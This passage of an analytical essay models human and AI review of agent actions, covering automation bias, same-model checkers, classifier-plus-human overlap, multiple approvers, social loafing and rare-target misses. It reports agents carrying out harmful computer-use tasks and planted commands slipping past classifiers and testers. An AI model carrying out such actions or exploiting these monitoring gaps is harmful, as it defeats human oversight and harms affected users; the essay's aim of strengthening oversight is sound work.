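An average can hide such effects. In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the tool, which made no significant difference on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. The tool raised the recall rate of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered that of the six most skilled readers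 on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The second result comes from only six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. If it holds more widely, an organisation that sends its best reviewers the hardest cases together with the machine's output may lose much of the benefit of their skill.

### Judging before seeing the agent's account

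Asking people to judge before they see the machine's output is not enough to remedy automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers, as in the earlier trial, to look at the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the tool's output.

Training may not be enough either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), which proposes a way to measure how far the errors of doctors and language models overlap, cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues. Doctors in the trial who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

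People can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite another trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which a model gave all the diagnoses the doctor listed in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. These figures come from a later analysis of 58 cases, but the gap is large. If a reviewer tells a model what they suspect before asking for its opinion, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the reviewer is right.

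Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's answer, but they did not test this. It would remove only the model's influence on the doctor, and cases that are hard for both would remain hard. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who had not seen the AI's answer were hardly better at telling when it was wrong than people who had.

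Reviewers can judge an action before they see the agent's reasons for it. The program could show the command and its likely effects, record the reviewer's provisional answer, and only then show the agent's explanation. For a refund, it could ask the reviewer to enter the right customer and amount from the original complaint, then compare these with what the agent proposed. In the running example, each percentage point added to the catch rate h is worth 0.10 per action. If judging first raised the cost of a review from 1 to 2, it would have to raise h by more than 10 points to be worthwhile.

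### Evidence the agent did not supply

Sometimes the reviewer knows only what the agent has told them. For example, both may believe that a live database is a test copy because the agent mistook it for one. Judging the action more carefully or sooner doesn't help in such cases.

The remedy is to add facts from another source. The program could look up when someone last used the database and which services depend on it, and show this in the prompt. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt also showed the user's limits and a log of earlier steps. Such a log is independent only if the system writes it. If the agent summarizes its own steps, the summary will include any misunderstanding the agent has.

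Zietsman (2026) came across the value of outside information by accident in small experiments on whether AI reviewers find bugs in AI-written code. Each function contained one planted bug that broke a convention in some field, such as how to interpolate interest rates. Zietsman noticed that the comments in the code stated the correct convention, so the reviewing model could compare the code with them. When the comments were neutral, the model missed the interest-rate bug in all five attempts. Each time, it flagged a different, harmless issue and marked the code as correct.

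Zietsman argues that developers should write automatic tests for what the code must do before they ask an AI to review it. Such tests caught all 15 bugs across three experiments, though this is a generous measure, since whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. An automatic test can still help with cases that everyone finds hard, because it compares the result with a stated requirement and doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something looks odd. For approving an agent's actions, the equivalent is a fixed rule, such as a check that a refund never exceeds the original payment.

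### Checkers that use a similar model

A busy reviewer may ask a language model whether an action looks safe, and some products replace the reviewer with a model. If the checker is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, their difficulty functions are probably similar, so the covariance between them is close to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

*SEAM* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which the agent and the checker are the same model. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on tasks where going ahead would cause harm. Separately, it showed the same model the same view and asked whether to stop or proceed. The table shows how often the model answered "stop".

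| Model and reasoning setting | Harmful tasks it carried out as agent | Harmful tasks it held back from as agent |
|---|---|---|
| DS-V4.1, no reasoning | 53% (189 of 354) | 92% (88 of 96) |
| DS-V4.1, high | 88% (200 of 227) | 99% (219 of 221) |
| DS-1017, no reasoning | 64% (203 of 319) | 95% (124 of 131) |
| DS-1017, high | 88% (69 of 78) | 99% (364 of 367) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, high | 81% (164 of 202) | 97% (241 of 248) |

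Without reasoning, DS-V4.1 comes close to the invented reviewer who catches 90% of test errors and 50% of the agent's own. A developer who tested this checker on harm that the agent already avoids would greatly overestimate it. Even so, a second look by the same model would have stopped at least half of the harmful actions in every row, so a checker with correlated errors can be useful. Its value also depends on how often it stops harmless tasks, since a model that stopped nearly everything would do well in both columns.

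People and models seem to share fewer errors than models share with each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four models to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods from AI-generated ones. Whether an image was judged correctly had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

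These figures probably exaggerate how differently people and models see the images. Each image had fewer than three human answers on average, so luck played a large part in whether people got it right. Random mistakes lower a correlation without making anyone a better checker. The models also all called every real photograph real and needed very strong evidence to call an image fake, so part of the high correlation between them comes from this shared threshold rather than from shared blind spots.

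Still, people noticed some things the models missed. One generated image showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, but a participant objected that nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. Most people correctly judged about 55% of the images that most models got wrong. On 15.2% of all images, most people and most models were both wrong, so neither group could have corrected the other.

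Using a reviewer model from another company sometimes helps. In Zietsman's third experiment, one bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed it in all five attempts, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule, but Google's Gemini caught it every time. All four reviewers missed a different bug in every attempt. That bug broke a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes. A second model may have learned a rule that the first did not, but it can't apply a rule it has never encountered. With five bugs and five attempts each, the experiment can only illustrate this point.

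Language models share a tendency to overlook missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check clinical notes written by AI. Given a correct note and a flawed copy, the models scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness. The paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewing text with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

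Missed omissions matter for approval steps because a harmful action can look normal except for something the agent skipped beforehand, such as making a backup. Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording of the instructions and letting models vote, but neither made omissions reliably detectable. Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. A checklist for deletions could work the same way, with items such as whether a recent backup exists.

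### A person behind an automatic filter

In Anthropic's planted-command test, a person and an automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 commands, so the test shows how far their errors overlap. The published figures are enough to work out how many commands were misjudged by both, by only the person, by only the classifier, and by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
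| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). A person who reviewed commands after the classifier would see only the ones it allowed, so they would catch 5% of the dangerous commands they saw, compared with the 13.6% that testers caught overall. Adding this person would raise the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

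In the running example, a filter with an 89% catch rate leaves about 1.1 harmful actions in every 10,000. Suppose a person reviews everything the filter allows, catching 5% of the remaining harmful actions and rejecting 3% of sound ones. Their review averts 0.06 of expected harm per action at a cost of 1.60. A reviewer who caught 90% of the remaining harm would still produce a net loss of 0.60 per action, and a perfect reviewer would produce a net gain of only about 0.11. Universal review behind a good filter is a poor use of people's time mainly because so little harm remains to be caught. Its benefit exceeds its cost only when L is above about 16,000 for the 90% reviewer, or about 280,000 for the 5% reviewer. The overlap between what the filter and the reviewer miss therefore matters most for the most damaging actions, where a developer would be most tempted to add a person as a last defence.

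The 5% is rough because it comes from only six rejections, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11%. The gap between 5% and 15% is unlikely to be chance if the commands were all different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it used. If the classifier's 116 misses were mostly repeats of a few commands, the 5% applies to little more than those few. Some of the missed commands may also have been less clearly dangerous than the rest, which would have given the testers better reasons to approve them.

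The testers did not know what the classifier had decided. Someone who knows that a filter has already passed an action may check it less carefully, as the readers seem to have done with unmarked X-rays, and could catch even less than 5%. But a developer who knows their own project might catch far more of what the filter misses.

A person can also review the commands a filter blocks and decide whether to release them. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they could overrule it and made the same decisions, the combined catch rate would fall from 89% to 13%. The real fall should be smaller, because a warning that a command had been blocked would presumably make people more suspicious. But a developer who lets users override a filter should test how they handle blocked commands, because careless overrides can undo nearly all of the filter's benefit.

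The overlap can be worse when the same person writes the filter and answers the prompts. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw than participants who had to review every action. After adjusting for which actions people saw, the gap was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 38). The prompts mostly covered actions that the rule-writers were already inclined to allow. If a colleague had written the rules or answered the prompts, the two checks would probably have shared fewer errors.

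### Measuring the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that any organisation could run on its own cases. People judge each case without seeing the model's answer, the model judges it separately, and someone scores both against a reliable reference. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases. The doctor is wrong in 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong and in 8.6% of the others, so the doctor's accuracy across all cases would overstate how often they would catch the model's errors.

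An audit of this size can reveal a large overlap in errors, but a small one could go undetected. Amoei and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.2 times the joint error rate expected if errors were independent. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Harmful agent actions may be much rarer than wrong diagnoses. At a base rate of 0.1%, 20,000 actions contain about 20 harmful ones. If a reviewer catches 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from 30% to 70%, which is too wide for most decisions about where to set a threshold.

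A developer can learn more from each error by showing the past harmful action to several reviewers, with the agent's original explanation, among a realistic number of sound actions. Some of the harmful actions should come from an audit of approved actions, because incident reports and past rejections contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

If the agent has made too few known errors to replay, the developer can plant errors in easy and hard tasks, measure the catch rate in each, and weight the two rates by the share of the agent's own errors that fall in each group. Strigini and colleagues use this approach to predict results in practice from a trial with a different mix of cases. In the two-task example, the reviewer catches 95% of errors on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones. The agent makes 10% of its errors on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, so the correct overall catch rate is 0.1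 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%.

Experienced people may be able to sort the tasks by difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues asked six senior readers to estimate how many of their colleagues would recall each cancer, and the estimates correlated at 0.84 with the number who did. Those readers already knew where each cancer was, which made their job easier than guessing in advance which tasks will be hard. The weighted figure may still be too high, because a planted error doesn't come with the explanation an agent gives when it makes the mistake itself.

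## What a second and third approver add

A developer whose reviewer misses too many harmful actions can require a second person to approve each one. Suppose k people review every action and any of them can block it, so the action runs only if all k approve. If they decide independently and share the same h and f, a harmful action gets past all of them with probability (1 − h)^k. The group's rates are then

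catch rate = 1 − (1 − h)^k

false-rejection rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

and the reviews cost kc. Two people who each catch 60% of harmful actions and reject 3% of sound ones together catch 84% and reject 5.9%.

### The value of the next approver

An additional approver matters only for actions that all k existing approvers let through. These include a share (1 − h)^k of the harmful actions and a share (1 − f)^k of the sound ones. By the same reasoning as for a single check, the next approver is worth

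p·L·h(1 − h)^k − (1 − p)·D·f(1 − f)^k − c

The table gives the total value per action in the running example (p = 0.1%, L = 10,000, D = 20, c = 1). Every approver rejects 3% of sound actions.

| Each approver | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (h = 90%) | +7.40 | +6.72 | +5.25 |
| Middling (h = 60%) | +4.40 | +5.22 | +4.62 |
| Weak (h = 13.6%) | −0.24 | −0.65 | −1.19 |

A strong reviewer misses one harmful action in 10,000 requests, too few to justify paying a second reviewer. A middling reviewer misses four, so a second is worth adding but a third is not. Adding weak reviewers makes things worse. As long as reviewers block harmful actions at a higher rate than sound ones (h > f), if one independent reviewer is not worth adding, neither is any later one, because each has fewer harmful actions left to catch and almost as many sound ones left to block.

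Since f is small, the best number of approvers is roughly

ln(p·h·L / (c + fD)) / −ln(1 − h)

rounded up. This is 0.75 for the strong reviewer and 1.4 for the middling one, so one and two people respectively. If L were ten times as large, the formula would add one strong approver, or about two and a half middling ones. A second strong approver breaks even when L is about 17,600. It therefore makes more sense to require second approvals for the few most damaging kinds of action than for everything an agent does.

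### How many objections it should take

A developer could instead block an action only if most approvers object, or only if all of them do. The table compares these rules for three middling approvers.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 60% | 3% | +4.40 |
| Any of three can block | 93.6% | 8.7% | +4.62 |
| Two of three must object | 64.8% | 0.3% | +3.43 |
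| All three must object | 21.6% | 0.003% | −0.84 |

Majority voting nearly eliminates false rejections, but these were never the main problem because each one loses only 20 units. A majority of three does better than one person only if a false rejection loses more than about 56 units, or nearly an hour of work at the earlier rates. Blocking an action only when every reviewer objects makes sense only if blocking does a lot of harm and letting the action through does little. People rarely add an approval step in that situation.

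Majority voting has a good reputation because of Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A majority of 101 independent middling approvers, for example, would catch about 98% of harmful actions. But if each voter is usually wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. One weak reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, while a majority of three such reviewers catches only 5%.

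### Approvers who miss the same actions

Two people looking at the same prompt are unlikely to fail independently, because a disguised command that fools one will often fool the other. The covariance formula used earlier for an agent and its reviewer also applies to two reviewers.

A simple model of this lets the chance of a miss, m, vary from one harmful action to the next. Suppose m follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and a smaller sum a + b means that cases differ more. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the mean miss rate is 40%, the same as the middling reviewer's. About 30% of harmful actions then have m below 10%, so almost every reviewer catches them, and about 13% have m above 90%, so almost every reviewer misses them.

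If approvers decide independently on any given action, the chance that k of them all miss is the average of m^k:

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

| Approvers | All miss, if independent | All miss, in the beta example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 11% |

Each miss is evidence that the action is hard to recognise, so the miss rate rises with each approver. The second misses 70% of what the first missed, the third 80% of what got past both, and the fourth 85% of the remainder. With these correlated misses, the second approver in the running example is worth −0.38 per action instead of +0.82, if false rejections stay independent. False rejections are probably correlated too, because the same odd-looking but harmless commands will worry both people. If they follow a beta distribution with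 the same sum of parameters, the pair blocks fewer sound actions and the second approver is worth about −0.09.

Correlation also limits what a vote can achieve. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated voters, provided their average correlation is small enough. In the beta example, the correlation between any two approvers is 0.5 however many there are, which is far too high. Even a very large group voting by majority would catch only about 62% of harmful actions, barely more than one person would. The group would reliably reject the actions that most people recognise as harmful and approve the rest.

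*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that Eckhardt and Lee's result about separately written programs also holds for using the same fault-finding method twice. In code inspection, for example, a second inspector with the same training and checklist will tend to miss what the first missed.

A developer who doesn't know how much two approvers' mistakes overlap can still work out the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, did this for a nuclear reactor protection system with two separate channels. They knew how often one channel's hardware failed on each type of demand, but only the average failure rate of the other channel's software. They assigned as many software failures as possible to the type of demand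 on which the hardware was least reliable, then to the next least reliable type, until they had assigned all the failures.

Suppose one approver misses 20% of the harmful actions in the easier half of cases and 60% in the harder half, and a second approver misses 40% on average. In the worst case, all the second approver's misses fall in the harder half, and 24% of harmful actions get past both approvers. In the best case, they all fall in the easier half, and 8% get past both. If the two approvers' misses were independent across all cases, the figure would be 16%. The worst-case and best-case figures assume that the approvers fail independently within each half.

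Bishop and colleagues also point out that if one channel is equally reliable on every type of demand, the two channels fail independently, however much the other's reliability varies. So a mediocre second check that is equally good on every case can add more than one that is better on average but fails on the hard cases.

### The engineering shortcut

Engineers who assess nuclear plants rarely have enough data to fit a distribution. Many use the five levels of dependence from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst judges how closely two human actions are linked, then looks up the chance that the second person errs if the first did. If the second person's ordinary miss rate is m, that chance is m at zero dependence, (1 + 19m)/20 at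 low, (1 + 6m)/7 at moderate, (1 + m)/2 at high, and 1 at complete dependence.

| Dependence | Both miss, if each misses 40% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | L at which a second strong approver breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16% | 1.0% | 17,600 |
| Low | 17% | 1.5% | 18,500 |
| Moderate | 19% | 2.3% | 20,500 |
| High | 28% | 5.5% | 35,100 |
| Complete | 40% | 10% | never |

For two people with the same miss rate, the low, moderate and high levels of dependence are equivalent to beta distributions whose parameters add up to 19, 6 and 1, so the beta example above is the high level. The formulas also make it hard to claim extreme reliability for a pair, because even at low dependence the second person misses at least 5% of what the first missed, however good both are.

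Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that THERP's dependence equations contradict Bayes' rule unless the two error rates are equal. Suppose one approver misses 10% of harmful actions and the other misses 86.4%. At high dependence, the equations put the share that both miss at 9.3% if the better approver goes first and 47.5% if the worse one does. The second figure is impossible, since the better approver misses only 10% in total. Herberger and Boring also object that THERP has no level for negative dependence, where one person's error makes the other's less likely. It therefore can't represent the most useful kind of second approver, one who tends to catch the harmful actions that the first misses.

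The levels are still useful to a developer with no data. Two colleagues on the same team who read the same short prompt probably belong at the high level until measurements show otherwise.

### Checking less because someone else will

We have assumed so far that each approver works as hard in a group as alone. Social psychologists have long found that people put less effort into a shared task than an individual one, an effect called social loafing. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it with others.

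A modest amount of loafing can cancel the benefit of a second approver. If two independent, middling approvers each had their catch rate fall from 60% to below 51%, the pair would be worth less than one approver working normally. If each approver's rate fell below 37%, the pair would also catch fewer harmful actions than that one approver.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, over 144 trials. People who believed they shared this task with a partner fully checked 84.6 trials on average, compared with 112.3 for people working alone. When the researchers combined the partners' work, at least one partner had checked 125 trials, 11% more than one person working alone. This took twice the staff, and the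 difference was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a real advantage for pairs, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the result concerns effort, not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers both. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. For a middling approver, a 25% drop would mean a catch rate of 45%. If they were independent, two such approvers would together catch 70% and be worth +3.79 per action in the running example, less than the +4.40 for one approver who makes a full effort.

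Accountability restored the advantage of pairs in the 2018 experiments. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had found a similar effect with 46 people in three groups. Those who knew that the researchers would track and report their individual performance loafed less than those who did not. Domeinski and colleagues had also found in 2007 that people checked less with a partner. Cymek and colleagues explain that the solo participants in that study already checked nearly everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

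A machine partner may have a subtler effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on 320 images of circuit boards. In one of two conditions, students checked boards that a robot had already inspected and marked, a common arrangement in factories. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

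Both groups spent the same time searching and uncovered the same share of each image. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people with a robot partner kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a log of how long each approver spends on a prompt would not reveal loafing. But the evidence is thin, because the published test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 and the difference could equally be due to the automation bias seen in the mammography experiment.

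### When a second inspector helps

Pairs can do much better than individuals when the task is a difficult search. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find the letter E in noisy images that resembled mammograms. Only 10% of the 320 images contained an E. In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The inspection was blind, meaning neither partner saw the other's marks.

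People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone. The pairs showed no sign of loafing. Their first inspectors found 50% of the targets and their second found 46%, so if their misses had been independent, the pairs would have found about 73%. The computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards, so the study shows what two inspectors achieve without seeing each other's results, but not how real colleagues behave after months together.

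Part of the pairs' advantage is extra time. They spent 15.3 seconds on each image in total, while people working alone spent 8.0. A manager deciding whether to hire a second approver should also consider giving the first one twice as long, though the experiment did not test this.

In a second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew someone would see their marks, spent 8.9. The second inspectors made far fewer false alarms. In the final quarter they found 34% of the targets, compared with 36% for people alone and 44% for first inspectors, but these differences could be due to chance. The combined score was 67%, close to the 70% that blind pairs scored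 in the same quarter.

These results give only weak support for blind inspection, since both arrangements worked about equally well. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which second checkers did much less checking when they could see a reliable partner's decisions. They were also doing two other tasks, like an approver who is writing code at the same time. In another study, of people checking documents, those who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not.

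Hospitals have used double checks for decades, with mixed results. In interview studies that Cymek reviews, staff who double-check medication doses describe feeling less responsible, skipping the check under time pressure and deferring to senior colleagues. A nurse who defers to a senior colleague adds nothing to that colleague's judgement, so the two checks are completely dependent in THERP's terms. The interviews can't show how often these habits let a wrong dose through.

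In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Some studies found that pairs detected slightly more cancers than single readers, another found no difference, and one reported that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. A comparison of blind and open reading found marginally more cancers with blind reading, again with slightly more false alarms. About 3 to 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, which is several times the base rate in the running example, and a missed cancer can be fatal. A small gain in detection may well be worthwhile in screening even when the same gain would not justify a second review of an agent's file edits.

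### How redundancy can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason is social loafing, which Sagan calls shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the work. Another is common-mode error, where the added part can make the whole system fail, as when a new guard is working for the thieves. The third is overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they believe the extra protection will keep them safe.

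Cymek and colleagues summarise Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which each new person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. Groups of two or three do better than one person, but larger groups eventually do worse. The turning point depends on how reliable each person is at the start. If a middling approver lost 15 percentage points for each colleague, two together would catch 70% of harmful actions, three 66% and four 48%.

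All three mechanisms could affect approval steps. Each extra approver gives attackers another account to steal. The thief can only block actions if every approver must agree, but can release a harmful one if a single approval is enough. Overcompensation is harder to prevent. A manager who has added a second approver may feel safe enough to give the agent access to the production database, which raises L for every action both approvers miss.

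Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, not that it usually does. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn reports some evidence from interviews with guards that harmful side effects occurred at US plants after 2001. He concludes, however, that the argument only shows a need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is strong enough to matter under certain assumptions, but its strength among real approvers depends on how much they loaf.

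### Choosing the second approver

The most valuable second approver is good at catching what the first one misses. Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions leak credentials and half destroy data. A security engineer misses 10% of the leaks and 70% of the data losses, while a database administrator misses 70% of the leaks and 10% of the data losses, so each misses 40% overall. If two of these engineers review every action, both miss 25% of the harmful ones, compared with only 7% for an engineer and an administrator. In the running example, adding the administrator to the engineer raises the value per action by 1.72, while adding a second engineer lowers it by 0.08.

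Giving approvers different information can make them less likely to miss the same errors. For a payment, one approver could check the bank details against the supplier's file while the other compares the amount with the invoice. If both see only the agent's summary, any mistake in it will mislead them both, whatever their expertise.

The software should also hide each approver's decision and comments until the other has decided. Showing the second approver only the actions that the first approved would save little work, because the first approves nearly all of them, and the second would know that a colleague had found nothing wrong. Given the results on individual feedback, a developer can also plant test actions and show each approver their own score. This costs much less than adding a third approver and may do more to keep the first two attentive.

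### A legal rule for two people

The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so either person can stop the action. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the most consequential uses.

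Under the original Act, this duty would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, and other duties for the same class of high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest. Whether the duty already binds an organisation depends on the final text of that amendment.

Separate verification allows the second person to know what the first decided. The Act's recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggest that having the system log both verifications automatically could be enough. Both people may also see the same two photographs under the same match notice, so a lookalike who fools one could easily fool the other. An organisation would get more from the rule if the second person checked something other than the face, such as whether the suspect was in the country that day.

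## How the rarity of harmful actions affects detection

The calculations so far have mostly varied the base rate p while holding the catch rate h fixed. But h may depend on p. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If reviewers of agent actions behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an agent's harmful actions as the agent gets safer.

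### Searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the test with 20 people, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The table shows the results for the ten who could not change their answers.

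| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The miss rate tripled while d′ stayed the same, so these people seem to have distinguished tools from other objects equally well throughout but needed more evidence before reporting a tool. The last d′ is imprecise because it depends on only about six false alarms.

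*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Rare targets mostly appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few studies went below 1%, so there is little direct evidence about a base rate of 0.1%.

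### Haste, slips and wandering minds

People may also miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, though this can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that someone who keeps answering "nothing here" gives up earlier each time, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants were answering faster just before a miss than just before a hit. But Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as a lower criterion would predict, but their frequent "present" answers did not get faster. And when Wolfe and colleagues penalised fast answers in 2007, people still missed many rare targets.

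Some misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff let their other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. With corrections included, this group missed 4%, 10% and 10% of tools at the three levels of prevalence. Many had noticed the tool only after the wrong button was already pressed. Ten people are too few to show that the effect of prevalence disappears, but the result suggests a simple safeguard for approvals, which is to wait a few seconds after the click so the reviewer can cancel.

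Boredom may matter more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do 1,420 searches each and, after a quarter of the searches, asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. The researchers attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering. Their evidence relies on people's own reports, and they couldn't control whose mind wandered, so it is uncertain how many more targets people would have found by concentrating.

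In an approval step, a more lenient reviewer at least blocks fewer sound actions. A reviewer who is distracted, or who stops opening scripts before approving them, has less evidence about every action, so d′ falls and the reviewer may not block any fewer sound actions.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory. All six who took part in the laboratory session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in ordinary work.

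The readers knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so it differed from ordinary work in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in ordinary work. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the miss rates, these give a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so skill may also have been lower in ordinary work, but 50 cancers are too few to tell.

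Other researchers have found the effect in airport security officers and cervical cancer screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between professionals and novices. But some medical studies failed to find it. Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. However, they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the criterion. When they reanalysed the radiologists' confidence ratings in 2008, they found signs of a criterion shift. In a more direct test described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, though the task may have been too easy to show an effect.

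Detection also depends on how often each kind of target appears. Players of the phone game Airport Scanner looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that detection fell logarithmically, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold drop in frequency. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees risky deletions could miss the first email to a wrong recipient.

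### Emails, AI drafts and approval prompts

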